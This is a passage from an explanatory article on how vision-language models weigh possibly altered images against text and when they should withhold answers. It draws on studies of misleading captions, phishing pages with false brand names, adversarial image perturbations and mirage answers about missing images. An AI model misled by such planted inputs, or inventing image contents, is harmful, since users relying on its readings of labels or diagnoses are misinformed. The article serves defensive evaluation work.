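Suppose the second check also catches 95 percent of attacks with 5 percent false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It confirms about 90 of the 95 attacks and 250 of the 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real attacks rises from 1.9 to about 26 percent, but the number of missed attacks doubles from 5 to 10. Because nearly three in four confirmed alarms are still false, a confirmed alarm justifies asking a person to look at the image but not accusing the sender.

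The calculation depends heavily on the detectors making independent errors. Two detectors that both blur and compress the image will tend to flag the same grainy photographs and miss the same stable perturbations. If the second detector always agreed with the first, the share of correct alarms would stay at 1.9 percent. A second photograph is a better check on a false alarm, because an honest user can take one in seconds and an unusual texture or reflection may not appear twice. But a dishonest sender can perturb the second photograph too, and for that case the service needs a source the sender doesn't control, such as the pharmacy's record of the prescription.

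Several alarms from the same sender are stronger evidence of an attack than one. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a seller who uploads 20 clean product photos should trigger one alarm on average, so ten alarms would be a good reason to look more closely. They wouldn't prove an attack, because all 20 photos may come from the same camera and show the same patterned cloth, and whatever set off the detector once could set it off every time.

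## Weighing an image as evidence

Detectors miss some altered images and flag many clean ones, so anyone who relies on an image has to decide how much weight to give it when it might be altered. In probability theory, the risk of alteration limits how strongly even a perfectly sharp picture can support a claim. Vision-language models instead seem to give less weight to pictures they can't make out, which may be little help against a false picture that is easy to read.

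### The reliability formula

Suppose a car-hire firm asks customers to photograph the driver's door when they return a car, and a model checks the photos. The claim is that the door is undamaged, and the evidence is that the model reports no damage. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that report is if the door is undamaged than if it is damaged. Multiplying the odds that the door is undamaged before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it.

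If the photo may be altered, the probability of the evidence is a mixture of two cases:

P(image | claim) = r × P(image | claim, faithful) + (1 − r) × P(image | claim, altered)

The vertical bar means "given", and r is image reliability. The same formula with "claim false" in place of "claim" gives the other half of the ratio.

In this invented example, the model reads "undamaged" from 99 percent of faithful photos of undamaged doors and from 1 percent of faithful photos of dented ones, perhaps because glare hides the dent. If a photo is faithful, that reading is therefore 99 times as likely for an undamaged door as for a dented one. But 5 percent of photos are altered, and the model reads "undamaged" from all of them, whether or not the door is dented.

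- If the door is undamaged, the probability of the evidence is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.9905.
- If the door is dented, it is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595.

Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 17 to 1. Someone who thought both states equally likely should now be 94 percent sure that the door is undamaged. If they knew the photo was faithful, they could be 99 percent sure.

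A better camera could not raise the ratio above 20 to 1, because even a model that never misread a faithful photo would classify 5 percent of the photos of dented doors as undamaged. In general, if an altered image always supports the claim, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / (1 − r).

| Image reliability | Ratio for a 99-to-1 photo | Probability from even odds | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
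| 100% | 99 to 1 | 99.0% | no limit |
| 99.9% | 90 to 1 | 98.9% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 99% | 50 to 1 | 98.0% | 100 to 1 |
| 95% | 17 to 1 | 94.3% | 20 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 90.1% | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 66.3% | 2 to 1 |

With r at 95 percent, improving the faithful reading from 99:1 to 999:1 raises the ratio only from 16.6 to 19.6. Halving the risk of alteration to 2.5 percent raises it to 28.5, so the firm would gain more from controlling where its photos come from than from buying a more accurate model. An alarm from a detector that misclassifies 5 percent of altered images and 5 percent of clean ones would lower r from 95 to 50 percent.

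### When the assumptions change

The example assumes that every altered photo supports the claim. This is realistic for a deliberate attack, but accidental damage doesn't consistently favor one answer. Suppose a badly smeared medicine label could be read as any of ten doses with equal probability. An altered image would then show any particular dose only a tenth of the time, and the ratio would be 65 to 1 instead of 17 to 1. The same 5 percent risk therefore weakens the evidence much less when it comes from faulty software or a bad camera than when it comes from someone who wants a particular answer.

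The formula also uses the same r whether the claim is true or false. Customers with an undamaged door have no reason to alter the photo, so this assumption is often wrong in the cases that matter. Suppose that 1,000 cars come back, 100 of them with a dent, and that half of the customers with a dent alter the photo. Only 50 of the 1,000 photos are altered, so overall reliability is still 95 percent. But the model reads "undamaged" from 891 photos of sound doors and about 50 photos of dented ones. The likelihood ratio is only about 2 to 1, and the photo raises the probability that the door is undamaged from 90 to just under 95 percent. The firm needs to estimate how often people alter photos when the claim is false, which an average over all photos can hide.

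Image reliability doesn't cover every way a picture can mislead. A customer might send an unaltered photo of the door taken before the accident, and it would reach the model faithfully. The probability of seeing an undamaged door in a faithful photo when the real door is dented should include this possibility. If 4 percent of customers with a dent did this, the ratio for a faithful photo would drop from 99:1 to about 20:1, before any allowance for alteration.

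An image that shows something improbable should also raise doubts about whether it was altered. With the original figures, suppose the claim has a 1 percent chance of being true before anyone looks at the image. A faithful image would raise that to 50 percent, but one with a 5 percent risk of alteration raises it only to 14 percent. The probability that the image is altered rises from 5 to 73 percent, because alteration is now the most likely explanation for what the model read. A medicine label that seems to prescribe a very rare dose therefore deserves more suspicion than one with a common dose, even if both photos arrived through the same channel.

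### Second copies and independent sources

If the hire firm runs the same file through the same model again and gets the same answer, it has learned nothing new about the door, because any alteration to the image is still in the file. A repeat can only correct a random misreading, which was a small part of the uncertainty.

The table continues the example with 95 percent reliability and even starting odds. All the evidence in each row points to an undamaged door.

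| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the photo | 17 to 1 | 94.3% |
| Two readings of the same file, with independent reading errors | 19.6 to 1 | 95.1% |
| Ten such readings | 18.2 to 1 | 94.8% |
| One reading, and a car-park attendant's glance worth 5 to 1 | 83 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Two photos with independent risks of alteration | 277 to 1 | 99.6% |

The attendant's glance is much weaker evidence than a faithful photo, but it adds more than any number of further readings of the file, because an altered file can't affect what the attendant sees. The firm combines independent sources by multiplying their ratios. Readings of one file all share the same 5 percent risk, so together they can't exceed 20 to 1, however many there are.

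Ten unanimous readings are slightly weaker evidence than two. If each reading of a faithful photo has a 1 percent chance of error, a long run without an error becomes a little suspicious, because an altered photo would produce unanimous readings every time. A hundred unanimous readings would be worth only about 8 to 1. Real models repeat many of their errors on the same file, so in practice the evidence would weaken more slowly, and the small gain from the second reading would also be smaller.

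*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect for several kinds of evidence, including police line-ups. In its line-up example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. If the police run the line-up badly, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time regardless of guilt. When guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and the chance of a bad line-up is 1 percent, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95 percent. If only 1 line-up in 10,000 is bad, the probability of guilt is highest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

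The analysis assumes that a bad line-up affects every witness and gives the police no information about guilt. Gunn and colleagues note that if faulty evidence still carries some information, certainty first falls and then rises as more of it accumulates. Blurred photographs carry some information, since several frames together can reveal what none shows alone. A perturbation that replaces the whole scene is more like the bad line-up, because it leaves little or no information about the original.

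Two sources can look independent but share a risk, as with two photos from the same customer or two models with similar encoders. It is more useful to ask whether a single fault or person could have falsified both.

### How models combine noisy sources

People combine their senses roughly as probability theory recommends. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes experiments in which people judged an object by sight and touch and relied more on touch when the experimenters added visual noise. People also consider how likely two signals are to come from the same source, which psychologists call Bayesian causal inference. This second judgement is closer to the reliability formula because it concerns whether a signal is relevant, not just how noisy it is.

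Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, ran similar experiments on nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models estimated quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths from an image, from a text version, or from both. The best simple way to combine the image and text estimates is to average them with weights inversely proportional to their variances. For example, if a model's typical error is twice as large with the image as with the text, the text should get 80 percent of the weight.

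In the line-length task, many of the models gave the image less weight when Ma and colleagues blurred it. GPT-5 Mini did badly in a different task, estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a path. It was nearly perfect with the text version, so it should have almost ignored its much less accurate reading from the image, but it still gave the image too much weight. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average, perhaps because it combined the two sources in a more complex way. A model's accuracy on each source separately therefore doesn't guarantee that it will combine them well.

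### When the text contradicts the image

An image often comes with text that should agree with it, such as a product description or a line in a database. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested what happens when the two disagree. They added a helpful, misleading or irrelevant passage to 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages, and warned the models in the prompt that the text might be wrong. The table shows results for five of the ten models on photographs with misleading text. The last column covers questions that the model would answer differently from the image alone than from the text alone, and counts only final answers that matched one of those two answers.

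| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with misleading text | Share that followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Deng and colleagues called this behaviour "blind faith in text", but the label fits some of the models much better than others. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, lost 35 points of accuracy even though it followed the text fairly rarely by this measure. Many of its answers must have matched neither the image nor the text, so the text may have interfered with the model's answers more often than it supplied them.

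The consequences can be serious when an attacker writes the text. In a test on phishing pages, models had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code. False brand names in the code lowered Molmo-7B-D's accuracy from 87 to 41 percent, while Claude Sonnet's stayed at 90 percent.

Telling models to focus on the image helped only slightly. Changing the instruction from "focus on the text" to "focus on the image" reduced Qwen2-VL-7B's average preference for text from 16.8 to 14.2 percent. Further training on 1,000 examples worked much better, raising LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with misleading text from 28.7 to 71.3 percent. But its accuracy with helpful text fell from 92.3 to 87.6 percent, so part of the gain came from making the model rely less on text in general.

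Results from later studies are less consistent. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) also found that misleading text made models fail questions they had answered correctly from the image. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models often favoured images instead when the input contradicted what they had learned in training. In one example, a model accepted a surprising fact from a picture but went back to its stored knowledge when given the same fact as text. When a picture and a passage supported different answers, changing their order could change which one the model followed.

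*Mixed Signals* (2025) argues that a model should ideally notice such a contradiction and report it instead of choosing a side. The percentages for following text or image don't show how often a model does this, although it would often be the most useful response.

### A rule that predicts the choice

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) offers an explanation for these conflicting results. Its dataset has 2,765 questions, each with a picture that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. For example, one picture shows a blue sky while its passage describes a grey one. Of the questions, 1,000 are about scanned documents, 1,000 about everyday photographs and 765 about real-world scenes such as traffic. The passages for the first two groups come from Deng and colleagues, which makes the studies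 easier to compare.

The researchers blurred each picture at five strengths and replaced 20 to 100 percent of the words in each passage with random ones. Including the undamaged versions, this gave 36 combinations of picture and passage per question. They tested four small open models on all of them, and later repeated the main tests on three larger models from the same families.

They measured each model's preference as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds between the two answers. Zero means that the model finds both equally likely, positive numbers favour the text's answer, and negative numbers favour the image's. They took the measurement four times, with the question alone, with the passage, with the picture, and with both. The first measurement gives the model's prior, its leaning before it gets any evidence. Subtracting the prior from the second and third gives the evidence from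 the text, eT, and from the image, eV. The rule for the fourth is

s = βT·eT + βV·eV + prior

where s is the model's preference when it has both sources. The weights βT and βV show how heavily the model counts each kind of evidence. They stay the same for every question of a given type, while eT and eV differ from one question to the next.

The study's averages for Qwen3.5-4B on undamaged real-world scenes illustrate the rule. The passage alone moves the model by 4.77 towards the text's answer, and the picture alone moves it by 1.65 towards the image's. The weights are 0.48 for text and 0.71 for images, and the prior is −0.10. The rule gives log-odds of 0.48 × 4.77 − 0.71 × 1.65 − 0.10, or about 1.0, which is roughly 2.7 to 1 in favour of the text. The model favours the text despite giving images the larger weight, because the passage supplies nearly three times as much evidence.

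#### How well the rule works

Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from conditions in which at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict the models' preferences on new questions with both sources damaged. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in preferences that the rule predicts, where 1 would be perfect.

| Model | R² | Text weight ÷ image weight | Text evidence ÷ image evidence, undamaged |
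|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |

The ranges cover the three types of question. The larger models had R² values between 0.76 and 0.87.

Two simpler rules fit the models' preferences less well. A winner-takes-all rule, in which a model follows whichever source makes it more confident, reached an R² of only 0.45 to 0.61, and a rule that gives both sources a weight of 1 reached 0.48 to 0.72. Letting the effect of one source depend on the other improved the fit by at most 0.001. The models therefore seem to add the evidence from both sources instead of choosing between them.

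The weights also predicted preferences under other kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out pixels instead of blurring the picture, and replaced the passages with fluent ones that supported the answer less and less. The original weights did almost as well as weights fitted to these new conditions, and the two R² values differed by no more than 0.021 for each of the four main models.

#### Blind faith, or stronger evidence

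On this account, the "blind faith in text" comes mostly from the strength of the text in these tests. A passage that states the answer outright is easier to use than a picture the model has to interpret, and the text supplied more evidence on average for every model and every type of question. Gemma3-4B often followed the text although it weighted text and images nearly equally. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave images more weight, which offset some of the text's advantage.

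The same rule can make a model favour the image when the picture is clear and the text is vague. Barua and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models in *Mixed Signals* leaned more towards images as the text became more complex. They point out that the weights might have changed instead, and that telling the two apart would require measuring the evidence from each source. Deng and colleagues had already found that models tended to follow whichever source they were more certain about, and often gave a third answer when they were certain about neither.

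The explanation is convincing for clear passages paired with photographs or documents, but it doesn't cover the order effects that the earlier studies found, because the researchers always placed the picture before the text. They also resized every picture to about 276,000 pixels, which shrank the scanned documents to roughly a fifteenth of their original size. Some small print was probably hard to read even before they added blur, which would weaken the image evidence for documents.

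The measurements also only approximate what a model would write. When the models reasoned about the same conflicts and picked one of two options, they gave the same answer after the options switched places in 75 to 80 percent of cases. In those cases, the choice matched the measured preference 75 to 82 percent of the time. This agreement is high enough to support the general pattern but too low to predict a single important answer.

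Explaining why a model follows the text doesn't show that it should. eT measures how strongly a passage influences the model, not how likely the passage is to be true. A fraudulent seller can write "genuine gold watch" as plainly as an honest one, and nothing in the passage itself would lead the model to give the lie less weight.

### Conflicts with stored knowledge

The prior in the rule can also mislead a model. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ten models on pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. A model that answers "yellow" might have failed to register the blue, or might have registered it but answered based on what bananas usually look like.

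The evidence favours the second explanation. A simple classifier could read the colour from the models' early layers about equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced a model's internal values with those from a picture of an ordinary banana, 60 to 84 percent of answers changed from the colour in the original picture to the usual one. The information from the image was therefore present and could determine the answer, but the model's expectations sometimes overrode it. This happened less in larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL.

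Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. If someone asks what colour the banana in the picture is, the answer is blue, whatever colour bananas usually are. But a surprising picture should count for less when the question is whether blue bananas exist, because it is more likely to have been altered. A system that treats images as evidence should first ask the model only what the picture shows, then adjust for how improbable the content is. Otherwise the model's expectations might be counted twice, or might hide the detail that should have raised suspicion.

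### Clean-looking altered images

Barua and colleagues mention adversarial attacks as one reason why text and images might conflict, but they tested only visible damage, so we can only infer what their rule implies for an altered image that looks clean. In the rule, blur matters because it reduces eV. The model can't make out the answer, so the image hardly influences it. The rule doesn't represent a separate judgement that the image might be false.

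Unlike blur, a successful perturbation produces visual tokens much like those of a clear photograph of something else, so eV may stay large while supporting the wrong answer. A misrendered image can have the same effect, since the wrong image may be sharp. If the rule holds for such images, the model will give them about as much weight as a faithful image of equal clarity.

Unlike the rule, the reliability formula also limits how much an image can count. Suppose an image on its own favours an answer by 1,000 to 1, and the model's weight for images is 0.8. The rule counts the image as about 250 to 1, and a clearer image would count for more. With 95 percent reliability and an attacker who wants that answer, the formula counts any image as at most 20 to 1. If models applied such a limit, a flexible statistical method should have predicted their preferences better than the simple sum. Barua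 and colleagues tried a random forest, which improved R² by at most 0.015. This suggests that the models had no strong limit, at least for the pictures in the study.

Some evidence points the other way. Models' answers about Nie and colleagues' altered pictures often contained traces of the original scene, so these pictures might be weaker evidence than real photographs of the target scene. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) comes closer to a direct test by attacking 200 photographs and measuring the effects at every layer of the model. It describes cases in which the perturbation corrupted the model's internal representation of the image but left the answer unchanged. This doesn't show that the model recognised the image as unreliable, because the perturbation may have been too weak to change the answer.

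A more direct test would repeat the experiment of Barua and colleagues with a perturbation instead of blur. Researchers would perturb each picture to support a different answer, add a passage that contradicts that answer, and compare the results with those for a genuine photograph that supports the same answer. If models can detect the alteration, they should follow the passage more often with the perturbed picture than the rule predicts from that picture's eV.

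Until someone runs such a test, a strong preference for either text or images looks risky. A false caption easily misleads a model that readily follows text, but a true caption may protect it from an altered image. Training a model to rely more on images, as Deng and colleagues did, might remove some of that protection, and they measured the benefit of this training only with faithful images.

A system can avoid relying on the model to weigh an image against text by collecting a separate reading of each. It sends the model the image without the text, reads the text without the image, and uses ordinary software to combine the results with a reliability estimate for each source. The likelihood ratios should come from error rates measured on known examples, not from how confident the model sounds. In the car-hire example, suppose the photo favours an undamaged door by 17 to 1, but the attendant's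 note reports a dent and favours a damaged door by 5 to 1. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are 3.4 to 1 that the door is undamaged, a probability of about 77 percent. The separate readings also show the firm that its two sources disagree, so someone should look at the car.

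## Deciding when to withhold an answer

A car-hire firm that is 94 percent sure a door is undamaged still has to decide whether to tell the customer so. The decision depends on how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer. The calculation is simple, but it needs a trustworthy probability. Vision-language models are poor at supplying one, and many will confidently describe an image they never received.

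### The threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs L, withholding costs c, and the answer is right with probability p. Answering then costs (1 − p) × L on average, while withholding always costs c. Answering is the cheaper choice when

p > 1 − c / L

If missing a dent costs the firm 50 times as much as sending someone out to look at the car (L = 50, c = 1), the threshold is 98 percent. At 94 percent, answering would cost 3 on average, three times as much as withholding, so the firm needs another check. If independent evidence, such as an image from a camera at the exit, is 10 times as likely with an undamaged door as with a dented one, the probability rises to about 99.4 percent and the firm can answer.

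The firm can also work out how much that check is worth. Suppose the exit camera check is correct 10 times out of 11. It will indicate an undamaged door about 86 percent of the time, and the firm will then answer. Otherwise, the probability that the door is undamaged falls to about 61 percent, and the firm sends someone to look. Excluding the check itself, the average cost is about 0.41, compared with 1 for withholding immediately, so the check is worth using if it costs less than 0.59.

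The threshold varies widely with the costs, which are invented here:

| Use | L | c | Answer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption in a photo album | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Damage to a hire car | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| Dose on a medicine label, with a pharmacist on the phone | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| The same label, with nobody to ask | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

The probability has to be calibrated, meaning that about 98 percent of the answers rated at 98 percent are right. If only 90 percent of them are right, each one costs the hire firm 5 on average, and the firm would do better to withhold them all.

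### Descriptions of images that never arrived

Withholding should be easiest when there is no image at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models without a picture or any warning that it was missing. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the nonexistent image without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image is missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. When the prompts included extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

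The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. Its answers gave diseases much more often than normal findings. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A skin photo that failed to upload could therefore lead to a cancer diagnosis.

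Test scores don't expose the problem. Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, so a model that scores 60 percent with images and 45 percent without keeps 75 percent of its accuracy. Four models kept 70 to 80 percent on average across six widely used benchmarks. Part of this is luck, since random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25 percent, a third of a 75 percent score. But the question text also contains many clues to the answers. A small text-only model, trained on questions from a chest X-ray test without the images, outscored both the leading vision-language models and human radiologists on held-out questions.

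These models date from 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, pairing each question with the right image, a black image, and wrong images from the same field and from another field. Mirages made up between 57.3 and 75.0 percent of trials, depending on the model; 75 percent was the highest possible rate because one trial in four used the right image. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the lowest rate, produced mirages for about 76 percent of the black or wrong images, and GPT-5.4 for about 97 percent.

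Those rates are probably too high, because the scoring software checked only for expressions of uncertainty and could count a correct description of the wrong image as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of scoring with a judge that also received a description of the model's input image. For ten open models given unsuitable images, the mirage rate was 70 to 98 percent without the description and 45 to 88 percent with it. Even the scores from the judge with the description were too high compared with human labels.

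Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train the models. During training, a model receives questions with the right images and adjusts itself to make the correct answers more probable. A model that ignored every image could still do well if the questions were predictable. Its average error would exceed the lowest possible error by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer when only the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image is known too. If 95 percent of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green, a question about a banana's colour leaves only 0.29 bits for the image to supply. Four equally likely colours would leave 2 bits. The training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in training discourages a confident answer to one.

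*Mirage Probes* (2026) finds evidence that mirages in open models come from two separate processes. In some cases the model answers from language patterns, and in others it forms false visual content internally and answers as if that content came from the image. Better training questions might prevent the first kind of mirage but probably not the second.

### Uncertainty that models do not express

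A model's internal state might reflect uncertainty that its answer leaves out. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with 1,404 matched pairs drawn from computer-generated physics videos. In each pair, one item has a definite answer, and a single change makes the other unanswerable. In 202 pairs, a wall hides the crucial event. In 500 pairs, the video stops before a chaotic scene, such as tumbling dice, settles. The remaining 702 pairs keep the video intact and ask a flawed question, for example about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear, so only half of the benchmark tests missing visual evidence.

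The score for each model is

score = accuracy × max(0, correct withholding − false withholding)

Accuracy is the share of answerable cases that the model gets right. Correct withholding is the share of unanswerable cases in which it declines to answer, and false withholding is the share of answerable cases in which it declines. A model that always or never declines scores zero. Of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.292. It answered 63 percent of the answerable cases correctly and declined 49 percent of the unanswerable ones, with 1.5 percent false withholding. GPT-5 Pro was more accurate, at 72 percent, but scored only 0.126 because it declined 18 percent of the unanswerable cases.

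Telling the models that they could say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient helped a lot. The best score rose to 0.568, for Gemini 3.1 Pro at a low reasoning setting. GPT-5 Pro's correct withholding rose from 18 to 64 percent, while its false withholding rose only from 0.7 to 1.7 percent. Anyone who writes prompts for a large model can get this improvement with little effort. Small models may start to withhold too often. Gemma 4 E4B's false withholding rose from 2.8 to 25.6 percent.

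Models recognised flawed questions more often than missing visual evidence. In the chaotic scenes, GPT-5 Pro declined to answer 23.8 percent of the flawed questions but only 0.4 percent of the questions about videos that stopped too early.

Pramono and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal values as input, to separate answerable from unanswerable cases. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random unanswerable case higher than a random answerable one. Random guessing would get 0.5. When they trained a probe for Qwen3-VL-8B on one group of videos and tested it on another, the AUROC reached 0.91, but this was the best of twelve combinations, and the weakest got 0.57. The researchers also used the test results to choose which layer of the model to report, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic.

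The probes worked about as well on unanswerable cases in which the model had given a confident answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened the internal signal with the "I don't know" instruction in place, Qwen3-VL-8B declined more than half of answerable cases, up from 11 percent. Without the instruction, strengthening the signal had almost no effect. The instruction seems to let the model act on information it already has.

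Like detectors that use attention weights, these probes are available only to someone who runs the model. They detect missing evidence, such as an event hidden behind a wall. Nothing is obviously missing from an adversarially perturbed medicine label that the model reads as a clear "four tablets", so there is little reason to expect the probes to flag it.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) suggests that altered images are a harder case than missing ones. The three leading models it tested rarely withheld answers under standard prompts, and a simple confidence threshold did better. The models did withhold answers when the image or text was absent, but tried to reconcile degraded or contradictory evidence. The finding on absent inputs fits poorly with the results of Asadi and colleagues, perhaps because the questions and prompts were different.

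The way researchers create unanswerable questions also matters. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that an earlier benchmark made tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A classifier could detect the unanswerable cases with over 99 percent accuracy from the images alone. A model that does well on such a test may only have learned to recognise the editing. The paper's benchmark instead uses unedited photographs that lack the evidence needed to answer the question.

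### Confident answers that ignore part of the image

An image can arrive intact and still have little influence on the answer. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured this influence by blurring the region a question is about and calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. Zhang calls a result below 0.05 insensitive. For a yes-or-no question, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 90 to 78 percent would just reach that limit.

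Across six open models and three sets of questions, between 40 and 97 percent of the results were insensitive, depending on the model and the test. In a check on one model, blurring the whole image almost always changed the probabilities, with only 6 percent of results insensitive. So the models did use their images, but they often relied on something other than the region in question.

The encoder's output usually reflected the blur even when the answer didn't change. For 83 questions insensitive to the blur, a simple classifier using each model's encoder output could tell blurred from original images in 72 to 79 percent of cases, but the model's most probable next word changed in only 2 to 11 percent. An unchanged answer isn't always a fault, because a blurred object may still be recognisable from its outline and surroundings.

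If blurring the relevant region of an image barely changes a model's answer probabilities, that is an uncertain sign that the answer is wrong. Zhang compared how well several signals separated right from wrong answers in 18 combinations of model and test. The best signal was the probability that the model assigned to its own answer in ten combinations, a mixture of signals that included sensitivity to blur in seven, and sensitivity alone in one. In one test the relationship was reversed, and Qwen3-VL made fewer errors on the questions where blurring mattered least. Still, measuring sensitivity can catch errors that a confidence threshold misses. In six examples, three models all gave wrong answers with more than 99 percent confidence, and blurring the relevant region hardly changed their probabilities.

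Changing what the image shows is a stricter test than blurring it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced objects in photographs, such as a baseball glove, with something unrelated and asked models whether the original object was there. The correct answer was always no, but six open models answered yes in 27 to 63 percent of cases, apparently because the rest of the scene made the object seem likely. A system that checks machines for safety guards could likewise report a missing guard as present, because a guard normally belongs in that scene.

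Lan and colleagues also added "unknown" to the possible answers. With no image, six of seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11 percent of the time. Under heavy noise, two of the larger models chose it about 80 percent of the time, while most of the others rarely did. In TRAPSBench, permission to say "I don't know" worked well. The results may differ because of the size of the models, or because adding an option works differently from giving an explicit instruction. Operators have to test the wording they plan to use on the model they plan to use it with.

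### Failing to see and failing to know

The right response to a doubtful answer depends on why it is doubtful. If someone asks which country a photographed palace is in, the model might not see the building clearly, might not recognise it, or might recognise it but not know where it is. A sharper photo helps only in the first case.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate these cases with a series of tests:

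1. They ask whether the picture shows the correct subject, and then whether it shows each of three wrong ones. The model has recognised the subject only if it says yes once and no three times.
2. They degrade pictures that the model recognises, step by step, and record the point at which recognition fails. This gives them examples of failures caused by poor image quality.
3. If the model recognises the subject but answers the original question wrongly, they ask again with the subject's name in the question. A correct answer now means that the model knew the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. Another wrong answer means that the fact is probably missing.

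These tests covered four open models, with questions about famous people, landmarks, logos, paintings and wildlife. The model lacked the relevant fact in 37 to 64 percent of cases and failed to recognise the subject in 6 to 26 percent. So a better picture wouldn't fix most failures on questions that need outside knowledge. The balance would be different for a medicine label, where the answer is printed in the image.

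Vo and colleagues trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model answers, then applied a matching remedy: repairing the image, naming the subject, rewriting the question or supplying the missing fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, but much of this gain came from GPT-5 supplying the missing facts, so it doesn't show how well the probes would work with a weaker source of help. The probes distinguished degraded pictures from unfamiliar subjects very well, but only for artificial damage. They were barely better than chance at distinguishing facts the model lacked from facts it couldn't retrieve.

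Vo and colleagues had GPT-5 repair degraded pictures by generating new ones. This remedy is unsuitable when the image serves as evidence, because an image generator can replace an illegible dose with a plausible invented one. A system that reads labels, receipts or scans should ask for another photo instead, and it shouldn't rely on the model to notice when one is needed. Cheng and colleagues (2025), whose study Vo and colleagues cite, found that models rarely flagged degraded medical images as poor, even when asked to, and went on to make inaccurate diagnoses.

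### Checks before an answer goes out

None of these signals gives a probability that an operator could compare directly with a 98 percent threshold. Ordinary software and a few extra requests can still catch many unsupported answers.

1. **Confirm that an image arrived.** The software should refuse to send a question about an image if the file is missing, fails to decode or is a single flat colour. Simple pixel statistics detected blank images almost perfectly in the tests by Miah and colleagues. Many services also report how many tokens they received, and an unusually low count suggests that the image got lost on the way.
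2. **Compare answers with and without the image.** If the model gives the same dose when it receives no label, its answer may come from the question alone. Asadi and colleagues recommend this comparison and report that a companion system for heart images, which includes it, reduced mirages to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy.
3. **Ask for a transcription first.** Besides helping the model to use what it has received, a transcription gives the software something to verify. It should include details that the question doesn't reveal, such as the patient's name or the prescription number, and the software should compare them with a record. Without that comparison a transcription proves little, since models also invent number plates and expiry dates.
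4. **Request a new copy or another source.** A new photo is the right remedy for blur, glare or a cropped edge. An independent record is better if the sender might be dishonest, or if the model can read the image but doesn't know the answer.
5. **Say what is uncertain.** "The label says paracetamol, but I can't read the number of tablets" is more useful than a refusal to discuss the photo. It also tells the user what to photograph again.

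The second check can mislead in both directions. If a label really does give the most common dose, the two answers agree even though the model read it correctly. An adversarial perturbation makes the two answers differ, but the difference comes from the attacker's change to the image. A difference therefore proves only that the model used the image, not that the image is faithful.

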